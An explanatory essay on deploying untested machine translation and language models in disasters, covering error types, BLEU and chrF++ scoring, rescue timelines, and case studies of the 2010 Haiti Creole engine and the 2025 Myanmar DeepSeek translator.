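# Deploying Language Models in Disaster Zones Without Time to Evaluate Them

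## What these tools do in a disaster, and why there is no time to test them

After an earthquake, flood or disease outbreak, many responders do not share a language with the people they are helping. Interpreters are scarce in the first days, and for some languages they are always scarce. Software now fills part of the gap. Dedicated translation systems, such as Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Meta's NLLB, only translate. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can translate, answer questions, and summarise and classify messages. A responder with a phone and a signal can start using either kind within minutes.

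Commercial machine translation has quickly expanded to more languages. In 2020, researchers and aid organisations put together TICO-19, a collection of pandemic-related sentences in 37 languages, more than half of which had no commercial translation system. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of the 37 now have at least one. But these systems may still translate a language badly, and in the first days of a disaster usually nobody on the spot has checked.

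One short message shows what can go wrong. Suppose a nurse in a flooded town wants every household to know this:

> Do not drink from the well. Mix one sachet in one litre of boiled water.

The sachet contains oral rehydration salts, a powder for people losing fluid through diarrhoea. If the translation drops the "not", the nurse sends families to a contaminated well. If "one litre" becomes "ten litres", the drink is too weak to do much good, and if "one sachet" becomes "five sachets", it is salty enough to injure a small child. The effect of a wrong word for "sachet" is harder to predict, but a family whose relief kit also contains packets of washing powder may mix the wrong one. All of these mistranslations would still read fluently.

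### Five uses, and who would catch a mistake

**Inbound translation** turns messages in the affected people's language, such as texts to a hotline, social media posts or a list of missing relatives, into the responders' own. Responders cannot read the original, but they notice at once when a translation is absurd. Bansal and colleagues record one such case, in which Gemini turned a Lingala sentence about Pakistan not evacuating its citizens from China into one about a Pakistani space launch. Plausible errors are much worse, because a responder would discover them hours later, when a truck reached the wrong village, or never. Translating from Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, the same model turned a report that Turkey had seized ventilators bound for Spain into one that Turkey was sending them.

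**Outbound translation** is into the affected people's language, for posters, text alerts and loudspeaker announcements. The nurse, for example, cannot read the message she is sending. Her readers can spot a garbled sentence, though they may have nobody to tell. They cannot spot a missing "not", because "drink from the well" is as well formed as "do not drink from the well". The first sign of the error might be more cases of diarrhoea several days later, which people would blame on the flood. The software is also weaker in this direction. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) found that translation out of English was consistently worse than translation into it.

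**Face-to-face conversation** needs translation in both directions, usually by voice. The translation company DeepL (2026) offered its speech translator free to local governments and non-profits after that year's earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan. Mistakes are easier to catch and correct here than in the other four uses, because a puzzled look or an answer that does not fit the question often reveals them within seconds, and the speakers can try again or point. A mistake can still go unnoticed when a frightened or polite person nods at a medic's mistranslated question.

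**Sorting incoming messages** matters when thousands arrive and only a dozen people are there to read them. The software labels each message by subject or urgency, and staff start with the most urgent. Ticona and Anastasopoulos gave the same report of a gas leak to Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, in several languages. The model rated it "Critical" in English, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. They had machine-translated the Marathi and Amharic versions, so translation errors may explain some of the difference. Either way, the office would not notice the mistake, because nobody reads the lowest-ranked messages.

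**Chatbots that answer questions** tell people where the clinic is, which papers they need and how to treat a burn. Aid organisations are adopting AI quickly. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* counts 20 AI projects at the organisation. People ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they are unlikely to notice a false one, and nobody else sees it unless someone reads the logs. A person given the wrong address for a clinic may find out by walking there, but wrong advice about a burn may never be discovered.

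### How the software produces a translation

Developers train a dedicated translation system on parallel text, often millions of sentences paired with human translations. The program converts a source sentence into lists of numbers and then builds the translation one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each word or word part in its vocabulary is, given the source sentence and the translation so far, and adds a likely one. Training adjusts the program until it assigns high probability to the human translations. NLLB works this way for more than 200 languages.

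Developers train a language model on ordinary text of every sort to predict the next piece from the pieces before it. They then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, most of them in English, as Ticona and Anastasopoulos note. Its ability to translate is largely a by-product. The model answers a request by generating a probable reply, which could be any text, so it can fail in ways that a dedicated translation system seldom does. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, language models sometimes returned a blank, a refusal or one syllable over and over. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for Kurmanji Kurdish, it returned Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script.

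Both kinds of software choose probable words, so their output can be fluent and wrong. Each word depends partly on the source sentence and partly on what normally follows in the target language. Where the software had little training on the source language, it relies mostly on what normally follows in the target language and produces a smooth sentence with little connection to the original, which researchers call hallucination. When Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever," it produced "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Listeners can hear a human interpreter hesitate when he doesn't understand, but the software's English is equally smooth whether it is right or wrong.

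A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Hausa is one, despite having tens of millions of speakers. The text that does exist may also be the wrong kind. Many of the hallucinations that Bansal and colleagues collected had religious themes or archaic wording, probably because scripture makes up much of the translated material in such languages. Medical words are especially prone to error. Several Fulfulde translations, for example, had "frog" where the original had "fever". *A fairer future starts with a conversation everyone can join* (2024), by CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language in aid, describes machine translation as poor for all but a few dozen languages. Outbound translation is the worst because the program must write in the language it has least training on, whereas inbound translation into English can draw on much more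 text.

### BLEU and chrF++

Researchers usually grade translation by comparing the machine's output with a human translation of the same text. BLEU, the oldest common score, counts shared words and shared runs of two, three and four words. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* gives the formula:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the human version, p₂ the share of its word pairs, and so on up to runs of four. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an output that is too short.

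If the human version is "Do not drink from the well." and the machine's is "Do drink from the well.", all 6 of the machine's words match, counting the full stop as a word, as do 4 of its 5 pairs, 3 of its 4 triples and 2 of its 3 runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these four fractions is 0.80. This is multiplied by 0.85 because the output is one word short, giving 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

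chrF++ also counts shared runs of characters, up to six long, along with words and word pairs. "Sachets" in place of "sachet" is simply a miss for BLEU, but it earns most of the credit under chrF++, so the score suits languages that build words out of many endings. Here are both scores for the lethal sentence and for a safe paraphrase:

| Machine output | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Do drink from the well. | 67 | 79 |
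| Never drink water from that well. | 0 | 40 |

The example is somewhat unfair because, as Google Cloud warns, BLEU is meant for whole collections of sentences and is unreliable on single ones. Over two thousand sentences, such scoring errors mostly average out, and the score becomes a reasonable way to rank systems. It still cannot show whether a translation kept a particular "not", a weakness Google Cloud also lists.

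In Google Cloud's rough guide, a translation with a BLEU score below 10 is almost useless, and the gist is hard to get from 10 to 19. From 20 to 29 the gist is clear despite serious grammatical errors, from 30 to 40 the translation is understandable to good, and above 40 it is high quality. Bansal and colleagues call a system usable for a language if it scores above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passes only one. To check these cut-offs, they had four people rate English output from four languages on a five-point scale. The ratings supported the chrF++ cut-off and suggested that the BLEU cut-off could be lowered to about 23, but they gave only seven data points, all inbound. Ticona and Anastasopoulos set stricter cut-offs on a close variant of BLEU, with more than 40 for following a situation and more than 50 for communicating with the public.

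### What a proper test takes, and how long trapped people have

Scoring a system takes little time once a test set exists, but making the test set is slow. Work on TICO-19, which covers the COVID-19 pandemic, ran from March 2020 to the middle of that year and produced 2,100 test sentences and 971 development sentences. Translators and reviewers for the smaller languages were hard to find. According to Ticona and Anastasopoulos, nothing comparable exists for other kinds of crisis.

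The next step is to have people rate the translations. Bansal and colleagues calculated that 42 rated sentences leave a margin of error of about 15%, and 168 sentences about 7%. Their raters compared English with English, so they did not need to know the source languages. Outbound translation needs raters who can read the target language, such as Dinka or Tigrinya. The last step would be a field trial, in which responders use the tool on real tasks and an observer checks whether the family that got the notice mixes the drink correctly. With recruiting and training, the trial would take weeks at least.

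A translation tool can take less time to build than to test. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a team built a Haitian Creole translation engine in under five days, and the Chinese-made tool for Myanmar's 2025 earthquake took seven hours to build, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese AI-powered translation aids Myanmar disaster response*.

People under rubble have less time than any of this testing requires. Tomak, Demirel and Demir (2024), in *Evaluation of the demographic characteristics and general health status of earthquake survivors*, surveyed 2,317 adults in a Turkish district wrecked by the 2023 earthquakes. Of the 331 who had been trapped, 323 got out within 24 hours, five on the second or third day, and two later, with one case unknown. Because only survivors could answer, the survey shows when they got out but not what their chances of surviving were. A University of Pittsburgh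 lecture reports that in the 1990 Philippine earthquake, 88% of trapped people survived on day one, 35% on day two, 9% on day three, and none from day four.

Rescue teams work on the assumption that the chance of a live rescue "dramatically decreases" after 72 or 96 hours, according to *COVID-19 and the expanding role of international urban search and rescue*, a paper on the 2020 Beirut explosions. Some people do survive longer, though. In Japan in 2011, rescuers found a teenager and his grandmother alive after nine days (CP24, *After an earthquake, how long can trapped people survive?*, 2026).

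This argument excuses a rescue team that uses an untested app on the first night, but it applies much less to a chatbot launched in the sixth week or to the notices a flooded town will need all season.

### Compared with what?

A perfect interpreter would be better than any of these tools, but the cases that matter here are those without one. A medic can gesture, which works for "where does it hurt?" but not for "one litre". A bilingual child can help, but will not know the word for "sachet" and may have to tell her own mother that the baby is dying. The two sides can use a trade language that both partly know, such as Swahili or French, but this excludes people who never learned it, often the old and the poor. CLEAR Global quotes an aid worker in Somalia who said that speakers of Maay must use Mahaa, the country's dominant variety, or lose their right to aid. Sometimes the two sides do not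 talk at all. CLEAR Global's *We’re waking up to the need for AI with a social purpose* describes Pashto-speaking families in Pakistan's Nowshera district who lost everything in floods and then could not navigate the systems set up to help them.

The case for using an untested tool depends on whether people will come to more or less harm with it than with whatever they would otherwise have used. The answer can differ between two languages in the same camp, and between two uses of the same app. A translation app doesn't have to be very good to help a nurse who has no other way to talk to people, but the same app is a poor choice if it stops her from looking for the schoolteacher two streets away who speaks both languages. When gestures fail, both people usually know it and keep trying, but if the app produces a fluent mistranslation about the well, the nurse may move on to the next house without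 noticing.

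## The 2010 Haiti earthquake: a translation engine built in under five days

*Facilitating Access to Multilingual COVID-19 Information via Neural Machine Translation* (2020) identifies Microsoft's work after the 2010 Haiti earthquake as the best-known attempt to build a translation system during a disaster. The case also shows the alternative, since Haitian volunteers were translating survivors' text messages by hand in the same weeks.

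The magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck on 12 January. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010) puts the death toll at more than 230,000, and *Leveraging LLMs for MT in Crisis Scenarios* (2024) cites estimates from 100,000 to over 300,000. About seven in eight Haitians speak Haitian Creole, but few of the arriving responders did, and no publicly available software translated it.

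### From request to release

On 19 January a colleague in the aid effort emailed Microsoft's translation researchers to ask whether they could build a Creole engine. Lewis (2010) reports in *Haitian Creole* that when they started, nobody on his team spoke the language or knew its grammar, and they had no Creole text.

They used statistical machine translation, a method that predates today's neural systems. The software lines up sentences with their human translations, counts which words and phrases appear opposite each other, and uses the counts to assemble a likely translation of a new sentence. Chris Quirk, one of the researchers, told Chang in *Translator Fast-Tracks Haitian Creole* that this can produce a system within hours or days once there is enough translated text, so most of the job was finding that text.

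After the earthquake, Carnegie Mellon University released Creole and English phrases, many of them medical, left over from DIPLOMAT, a speech translator it had worked on in the 1990s and then abandoned. Government agencies had documents in Creole, often as PDFs that somebody had to clean up one at a time. Volunteer websites offered glossaries. There was also a Creole Bible, though Lewis found its language "stilted" and archaic. Text messages from survivors, with translations by volunteers, came in as the work went on. Within a couple of days the team had also found a fluent speaker with training in linguistics, and native speakers who could translate and correct.

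The engine had to learn Creole largely from the Bible. A year later, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and others pooled much of this material for a research competition, which *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) describes. The Bible supplied 850,000 of the collection's roughly 1.1 million words, and the text messages supplied 35,000.

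The engine went public on 24 January, four days, 17 hours and 30 minutes after the team began. Microsoft told users that it was "experimental", that new languages normally had to pass a higher threshold for quality testing, and that the likely benefit justified releasing it early. Microsoft was candid in the announcement, but did not mention there that translation might be weaker in one direction, and did not advise against any particular use, such as medical instructions.

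By the time the engine was ready, twelve days had passed since the earthquake, and hardly anyone still under the rubble could have been alive. Nobody had asked Microsoft for an engine during the first seven of those days.

### Four ways to write "me"

Creole spelling had not settled, and people texting from a ruined city did not stop to check it. Lewis lists many variants, of which these are a few:

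| Full form | Meaning | Also written |
|---|---|---|
| mwen | I, me, my | m, 'm, m' |
| li | he, she, it | l, 'l, l' |
| avèk nou | with us | avèn |
| di mwen | tell me | dim |
| mèsi | thank you | mesi |

This kind of software treats each spelling as a separate word. There was little training text, so splitting the occurrences of "mwen" among four spellings left few examples of each. Lewis's team therefore expanded the contractions to their full forms, both in the training text and in what users typed.

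Accents were harder. When translating Creole into English, the team stripped them out, since it knew of no two words that this would confuse in a way that mattered. Stripping accents does not work for English into Creole, because the engine has to write them itself. Its training text had most accents right, but some were missing, and the team found no consistent way to restore them.

The same thing happened with an idea for filling gaps in the vocabulary. Much of Creole comes from French, so the team was experimenting with respelling French words phonetically in Creole, as with French "blessé" (wounded) and Creole "blese". Many of the resulting words would not exist. That does no harm when translating text messages from Creole, because nobody will text those words, but when translating into Creole the engine could put one on a notice.

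Phone networks also introduced errors. In one message that Lewis reproduces, a family in the Delmas district asked for help, tents and food, but the "è" in "èd", the Creole word for "help", arrived as a question mark.

### What the scores meant for a survivor

Lewis gives no score for the engine that went public on 24 January. His figures are for a version released after months of work and several updates, when the team had about 150,000 pairs of translated segments. That version scored BLEU 29.89 from Creole into English and 18.30 from English into Creole on 586 sentences that the team had kept out of training. On Google Cloud's rough scale, the first score is at the top of the band where the gist is clear despite serious grammatical errors, and the second is in the band where the gist is hard to get.

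Even these figures probably overstate the engine's quality. Of the 586 test sentences, 550 came from the Carnegie Mellon collection, which was also a source of training text, and only 36 were text messages. In the 2011 competition, most systems scored about 4 BLEU points lower on survivors' original messages than on the same messages after a Creole speaker had cleaned them up. Lewis's team had begun a human evaluation but had no results when he wrote, and the follow-up paper a year later reports none.

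The gap between the two directions is hard to interpret because BLEU scores in different languages are not strictly comparable. BLEU also gives no credit for "mesi" where the human translator wrote "mèsi", though any Haitian would read it without trouble, so some of the gap is due to spelling. The rest, whatever its size, affects survivors, who are the least able to resolve a bad translation. A relief worker can guess at the meaning of a garbled plea for water, and responders in Haiti generally tried to phone the sender to confirm the details, but a survivor reading a garbled notice about the well usually has nobody to phone.

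### The volunteers of Mission 4636

While Microsoft's team was collecting text, a human translation service was already running. Mission 4636 let anyone in Haiti text the number 4636 for free. Its organisers launched it within 48 hours of having the idea, and the line was working by 18 January, the day before the email reached Microsoft. Most phone masts were back in service, and radio stations publicised the number.

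About 2,000 volunteers who spoke Creole or French, in at least 49 countries, translated the messages. Each saw one message at a time on a web page, typed an English version, chose a category such as "water shortage", and marked the place on a map. Their work went straight to responders, chiefly the US military. The service handled about 80,000 messages. Robert Munro, then a linguist at Stanford University, ran the volunteer platform. His summary on his blog, Jungle Light Speed, gives a typical turnaround of five minutes, and the median was just under that. *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti*, his earlier account, gave it only as under ten minutes.

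Volunteers in a chat room on the same page solved problems that no translation engine of the time could. One asked whether "akwatab" was short for drinking water, and another knew that it was a tablet for purifying water. Someone needed the location of Thomassin, where the online map showed no street names, and a man who knew the place "like my pocket" supplied the coordinates. When a message mentioned a centre treating burns, a volunteer recognised it as a cousin's hospital.

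Munro later compared these volunteers with a group of students in Boston, almost none of them Creole speakers, who placed some of the translated messages on a public map built with software from the non-profit Ushahidi. The volunteers took a median of under five minutes to translate and locate a message, while the students took a median of over four hours when they worked out locations on their own. To judge accuracy, Munro used about 1,000 messages that a humanitarian organisation had since located again with better maps and no deadline. The volunteers had a slightly smaller median error and the students a smaller average error, though the difference in averages was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose clearly when the students refined locations that the volunteers had already marked.

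Part of the speed gap must come from the students copying reports by hand from spreadsheets into the mapping software. Munro was also judging a service he had run himself, and he was in open dispute with Ushahidi over who deserved the credit. Still, neither the copying nor Munro's stake in the outcome is enough to explain the difference between five minutes and four hours, and the finding that outsiders improved the volunteers' locations is unfavourable to his own side. He estimated that Haitians at home and abroad did at least 90% of the processing. Fred Michel, a graphic designer in Montreal, handled more than 4,000 messages alone.

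The quality of the translations is less clear. Munro wrote in 2010 that he had not had the resources to study it. He could check the categories volunteers assigned, because some messages came up twice. Different volunteers agreed on emergencies 94% of the time, once he had set aside two badly defined categories. For the 2011 competition, Creole speakers rechecked some of the translations and found that volunteers had summarised some messages or left parts out. In one message from the Petit-Goâve area, the volunteer kept the request for tents and cold medicine but dropped the fever and a complaint about how UN peacekeepers were treating people. A doctor would want to know about the fever, though a busy volunteer may well drop details that a responder can't act on.

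Claims that the service saved lives rest on what responders told Munro, who reports that it saved hundreds of people and helped aid reach thousands. The military did not publish its case records. Munro thinks the service played little part in rescues from rubble and helped mostly by identifying places that aid had missed, such as a camp of about 2,500 people in Diquini. The most famous rescue story probably did not involve the service. Callison-Burch and colleagues repeat Hillary Clinton's account of a girl and two women whom a rescue team pulled from a collapsed supermarket after the three had texted for help, but according to Munro, they had texted their families.

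Volunteers also tired, and appeals for new ones brought almost nobody who stayed. Everyone still translating in large volumes after the fourth week had been there in the first. From the sixth week, paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over, and they ended up doing about a quarter of the work. Munro recommends roughly ten people with local ties for every outsider, and he would not use a volunteer crowd in a war, where nobody could vet them properly. Within those limits, he makes a strong case for using the diaspora as the main workforce, because its members knew the slang and the streets and were already looking for a way to help.

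### Messages with names in them

Survivors put names, addresses and phone numbers in their texts, so Mission 4636 kept the messages off the public web and asked the students in Boston to publish only categories and locations. The students hid the senders' numbers, but for about 5% of all messages they published the text itself, including names and any numbers people had typed.

Two professors had told the students that this was acceptable if senders knew their messages were going to a public map. A researcher later interviewed 15 people whose messages were on it. All remembered 4636, but only two had heard of the map. The US Department of Homeland Security had put the site on a list of 50 that it was monitoring.

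Even messages kept off the web were shared outside the relief effort. CrowdFlower, which hosted the translation work from the third week, passed copies to Microsoft as training data, and Lewis's team was still removing personal details from them when he wrote his paper.

### Who used the engine

Mission 4636 never used Microsoft's engine, or the one Google released some days later, in its message stream. Munro had considered automatic methods at the start but decided they would not be accurate enough, and he thought it irresponsible to try unproven technology on messages that lives might depend on. Some volunteers did use a small dictionary-based translator that one of them had built. The volunteers' translations became some of the most relevant training text for Microsoft's engine.

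Lewis states that relief workers used the engine in the field, but gives no examples. The only measurement of its use comes from Lewis, Munro and Vogel (2011), in *Crisis MT*. They took a random sample of 200 entries from the many thousands in the engine's logs for the first couple of months, and sorted them by hand into relief-related, common expressions, chat and unknown. About 5% looked relief-related.

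The 5% represents only about ten entries, and with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The researchers call 5% conservative, because many entries were fragments and they left doubtful ones out of the relief category, and some of the "common expressions" may also have come from aid workers. The figure shows that somebody typed relief-related text into the engine, but not whether the translation was right or whether anyone acted on it.

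By 2020 the estimate was being stated more firmly. *TICO-19* (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan et al., 2020) cites it as "at least 5 percent" and calls it tantalising evidence that aid workers use public tools. The paper also notes that there were no published accounts of how widely people use such tools in crises. The evidence of use for the field's most celebrated deployment therefore consists of about ten lines in a log.

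### The Crisis Cookbook

Lewis, Munro and Vogel argued that Creole had been an easy case for two reasons, and they did not expect the next disaster to be as easy. The web and Carnegie Mellon's old project held a surprising amount of translated text. Creole words also hardly change their form, so a small collection covers them well. In Turkish, "from our houses" is the single word "evlerimizden", and "house" has dozens of other forms, most of which a small collection would never contain. A language picked at random is more likely to resemble Turkish than Creole in this respect. Haiti also had a working phone network and a large diaspora with internet access, which they did not count among its advantages.

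They proposed preparing before a disaster by assembling a "Crisis Cookbook", a standing collection of English text for volunteers to translate as soon as the language was known. It would include the village health manual *Where There Is No Doctor*, the Carnegie Mellon medical phrases, the Red Cross emergency phrasebook, official crisis vocabulary, and anonymised text messages from earlier disasters. Relief workers would use the translated sentences as fixed phrases, and the same sentences would help train a translation engine. They also proposed a ready-made website for volunteer translators, already connected to commercial engines, and a phone app that worked offline.

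They illustrated it with an earthquake on an invented island, Palladi. Volunteers start translating the collection on day 2, and the first sections reach aid workers on day 3. Microsoft and Google release translation engines on day 4. From then on, an engine drafts a translation of each incoming message and a volunteer corrects it. By day 10 the engines are good enough for most messages to go directly to aid organisations, and volunteers handle only the difficult ones.

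Much of this is sensible. On Palladi, people write the material that survivors will read, while the machine mostly drafts what responders will read, which fits the difference between 18.30 and 29.89. The weak point is day 10, when the engines have "sufficient quality" but nobody on Palladi tests them, and the plan sets no score or error rate they must reach before the volunteers stop checking.

Between the Haitian earthquake and the proposal of July 2011, volunteers corrected machine translations to help monitor a referendum in Southern Sudan, map the 2011 tsunami in Japan and run an earthquake exercise in Colombia. Commercial engines already covered the languages used, which were Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. Even so, the engine in the Colombian exercise translated the names of neighbourhoods, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding people.

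Few similar efforts followed for low-resource languages. In *More than Tweets*, Cadwell, O'Brien and DeLuca knew of only two cases where a translation system had been quickly built and deployed for a crisis: the Haitian one and a 2016 Kurdish one that worked offline for use on rescue ships in the Mediterranean and on remote Greek islands. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) still repeats the complaint that there have been "alarmingly few attempts", and notes that the recommendations from INTERACT, a European project on crisis translation, apply mainly to human translators.

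Cadwell and colleagues also question the Cookbook's assumption that disasters share a fairly narrow vocabulary that can be collected in advance. They looked at what aid organisations asked Translators without Borders, a non-profit, to translate for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh between October 2017 and February 2019. The requests came to more than a million words in 16 areas of aid work. In a sample of 111 documents, messages to the public made up only 8% of the words and training materials 60%. Half of all requests allowed more than four days for translation. These findings are a good reason not to expect one prepared collection to serve a whole relief operation. They are much weaker evidence about the opening days, for which the Cookbook was mainly meant, because the translators began work over a month after the refugees started to arrive.

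TICO-19, the set of pandemic sentences, is the closest thing to a Cookbook that anyone has produced. Lewis co-wrote the TICO-19 paper, which cites the 2011 proposal as a model for future crises. The set reuses about 140 of the English phrases that Carnegie Mellon released for Haiti. The TICO-19 team first met on 20 March 2020, nine days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

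## The 2025 Myanmar earthquake: a language-model translator built in seven hours

When an earthquake struck central Myanmar in the early afternoon of 28 March 2025, language models could already write Burmese, so nobody had to collect text and train a translation engine first, the way Microsoft had for Haitian Creole.

China sent more than 500 rescue workers, according to *DeepSeek-powered translation service aids Myanmar earthquake rescue* (2025), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The first foreign team, from Yunnan province, arrived 18 hours after the earthquake. Around Mandalay, trapped people, volunteers and local officials gave information in Burmese, often in half-finished sentences.

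The fullest account of the translator comes from Han Lintao, a vice dean at Beijing Language and Culture University who led the work. *不是对手而是伙伴* ("Not rivals but partners"), a feature in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报), published his account more than a year later, in May 2026.

### From request to launch

Chinese rescuers asked for the tool, and Han's team built it in seven hours the day after the earthquake. The team consisted of four native Burmese-speaking translation students and some language-model engineers and translation teachers. The site went live at 22:52 on 29 March. If Han's times are Beijing times, that was about 32 hours after the earthquake and about 14 hours after the Yunnan team arrived. China's emergency management authorities passed the site to the crews.

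The team could build the translator so quickly mainly because of DeepSeek, a language model developed in China that anyone can download. It had already learned Burmese from its training text, and it wrote the website's basic code within seconds. People then reworked the security checks and the handling of Burmese characters, a known problem because some phones still use Zawgyi, an older encoding that turns standard Burmese text into gibberish.

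Han also credits software from the 2022 Winter Olympics, for which the team had helped build a bank of 125,000 terms in eight languages and a Chinese–English translation system for sport. The reused parts he lists are PHP, MySQL and Bootstrap, which are free and widely used, so the Olympic work probably helped more by giving the team experience than by supplying code. He calls that work the "seed" of the platform's rescue phrases, but Chinese–English sports text contains no Burmese.

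An organisation was also already in place. Beijing Language and Culture University's *The Secretariat of the National Emergency Language Service Corps* (2025) describes a volunteer alliance, founded in April 2022 and run from the university, that works on contingency plans and team building between emergencies. It had responded to an earthquake in Tibet earlier in 2025. Most important, four translation students who spoke Burmese were available, and few universities could find four who speak Dinka or Kanuri.

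Skipping the training stage made it easier to overlook evaluation. Microsoft's team could hold back some of the Creole sentences it had gathered and use them to score its engine. A team that gathers no text has to make a test set separately, and may not think to do so.

### Fifty phrases in under an hour

Before the launch, the team translated, proofread and recorded 50 core emergency phrases in less than an hour. The site displayed each one in Chinese and Burmese with a pronunciation guide, so a rescuer could show the phrase, play it or try to say it.

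Han told CGTN's *China-developed LLM helps with rescue efforts in Myanmar* that he gave the students several model-written drafts, including one from DeepSeek and one from ChatGPT, and that they thought DeepSeek's was the best. He has not published how many phrases they compared, how much the drafts differed, or whether the students knew which model wrote which. Still, four native speakers reading real rescue phrases were a better guide than a general ranking of models, and DeepSeek may well be better than ChatGPT at translating from Chinese.

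The checking stopped there, as far as any published account goes:

| Part of the platform | What people checked |
|---|---|
| The 50 phrases, as text and as recordings | Burmese speakers proofread them |
| New sentences, Chinese into Burmese | Only indirectly, when the students compared drafts |
| Replies, Burmese into Chinese | No check described |
| Speech recognition in either language | No check described |
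| Phrases added after the launch | No check described |

If "Do not drink from the well" was among the 50 phrases, a student who saw it translated as "Drink from the well" would have corrected it for every rescuer from then on. If a rescuer typed the same warning into the free-text box, DeepSeek's immediate translation would look just as trustworthy on a phone screen, but nobody who knew both languages saw it before the family did.

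Even if all 50 phrases were perfect, they would not show that the free-text translations were reliable, because students had corrected DeepSeek's drafts of the phrases. The number of drafts the students had to change would have given the platform its first error rate without extra work, but the team has not published it.

Fixed phrases also translate only one side of a conversation. A rescuer can play a recording that asks how many people are inside, but the reply comes in unscripted Burmese. The phrases therefore work best for questions that people can answer by nodding, pointing or holding up fingers.

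Han says the platform's store of sentences grew from the original 50 as people used it, but he does not say whether a Burmese speaker checked the additions. If nobody did, the checked and unchecked sentences would gradually have become impossible to tell apart.

### Why rescuers wanted voice, and what it adds

People digging through rubble wear thick gloves, which make typing Chinese characters nearly impossible. The team added voice translation at 22:43 on 30 March, after requests from rescuers, along with a map for place names. By then about 56 hours had passed since the earthquake, leaving about 16 of the 72 hours that rescue teams regard as critical. Before that, a gloved rescuer could tap on a recorded phrase but had to take off a glove for anything else.

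In voice translation, one program turns speech into text, a second translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. The second program receives only the text, so if the first transcribes a sentence incorrectly, the second will translate the incorrect sentence.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested nine dictation set-ups and describes how they fail. OpenAI's Whisper-1 had the lowest error rate on quiet and whispered English, but it also produced text for every recording that contained no speech. Another set-up got 61% of whispered words wrong, nearly always by leaving them out. A third lost one of the languages in 11% of recordings that mixed two. The test did not cover Burmese or collapsed buildings, but a site with generators running, faint voices and two languages could cause all of these failures.

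Speech recognition is harder in Burmese than in English. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) includes a speech recognition test on one collection of recordings in several languages. In English, the best systems got about one word in twenty wrong. For Burmese, the paper divides the number of wrong, missing and extra characters by the number of characters in the correct text, so a perfect transcript would score 0 and an empty one 1.00. Google's Gemini 2.5 did best, at 0.73. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio scored 0.98 and Whisper large v3 scored 1.55.

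Differences in spelling or encoding may have inflated those numbers, and Han's team had speech specialists who may have used a recogniser made for Burmese. Even so, the numbers are bad enough that nobody should assume the voice function understood survivors. It was much safer to rely on for rescuers' speech, because speech recognition works well for Chinese. The Chinese speakers were the ones wearing gloves, so the part of the voice function that solved the original complaint was also the more reliable part.

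A simple safeguard in the other direction is for the phone to display its Burmese transcript, so the speaker can shake their head if it is wrong. This works only if the speaker can read and isn't trapped under rubble where they can't see the screen.

### People translated the calls for help

As in Haiti, volunteers handled the survivors' written messages. Yang (2025), in *Tianjin teacher's Burmese proficiency aids quake rescue*, reports that Burmese-language students and staff at Han's university translated distress messages from the internet into Chinese, marked the details on a map and sent it to the rescue teams.

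Cao Lei, who teaches Burmese in Tianjin and had worked for four years on a dam project in Myanmar, volunteered with a separate disaster information centre. He translated up to 100 messages on the first day, and later worked from 8 a.m. on Sunday until 2 a.m. on Monday. Early requests came mainly from homes and commercial buildings in Mandalay, and many later ones from schools and temples. He also helped verify information, which a translation program does not do.

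It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone deliberately kept this inbound translation away from DeepSeek, but dividing the work this way was sensible. A volunteer reading a Facebook post has only the text and needs to know what the writer probably meant.

The arrangement also depended on a small group of people. Cao could not have kept up 18-hour days for long, and the students who proofread the phrases belonged to the same small pool of Burmese speakers at the university. The hour that four students gave to proofreading was well spent, since hundreds of rescuers could reuse the 50 sentences.

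### How many people used it

The published figures do not fit together:

| Account | Users | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 2 April 2025 | – | over 2,850 |
| CGTN, April 2025 | over 700 unique users in Myanmar | – |
| Han in Xinmin Evening News, May 2026 | over 700 requests for help served | over 50,000 |

The last figure is more than 17 times the first, and the dates make the gap stranger. Han places the 50,000 translations within the first 72 hours, which ended on 31 March, two days before Xinhua reported 2,850. The platform was live for less than 40 of those hours, so it would have had to average about 20 translations a minute.

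The two figures may count different things. One could be the sentences users submitted, and the other every phrase the site displayed or every request its software sent to the model. The 50,000 could also be a later total attached to the wrong period. The 2,850 is more believable for the first days because it works out to about four translations per user, while 50,000 would mean more than 70.

The meaning of the 700 figure also changed. In April 2025 it was the number of people who had used the site, and Global Times' *China launches DeepSeek-based emergency translation platform, supporting Myanmar quake relief efforts* (2025) gave the same count, citing the Chinese embassy. By 2026 it had become the number of requests for help. The original count is ambiguous, because websites usually count a "unique user" by device or browser. If 700 people did use the site, at least some were probably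 not Chinese rescuers, who numbered only a little over 500.

### No error rate, no complaints, no review

Nobody seems to have published an error rate, a user complaint or an independent review of the platform. Chinese teams had rescued nine survivors by 2 April, but none of the accounts links the platform to a particular rescue. Han told CGTN that the translations were "fully meeting" the teams' needs, but gave no measurement.

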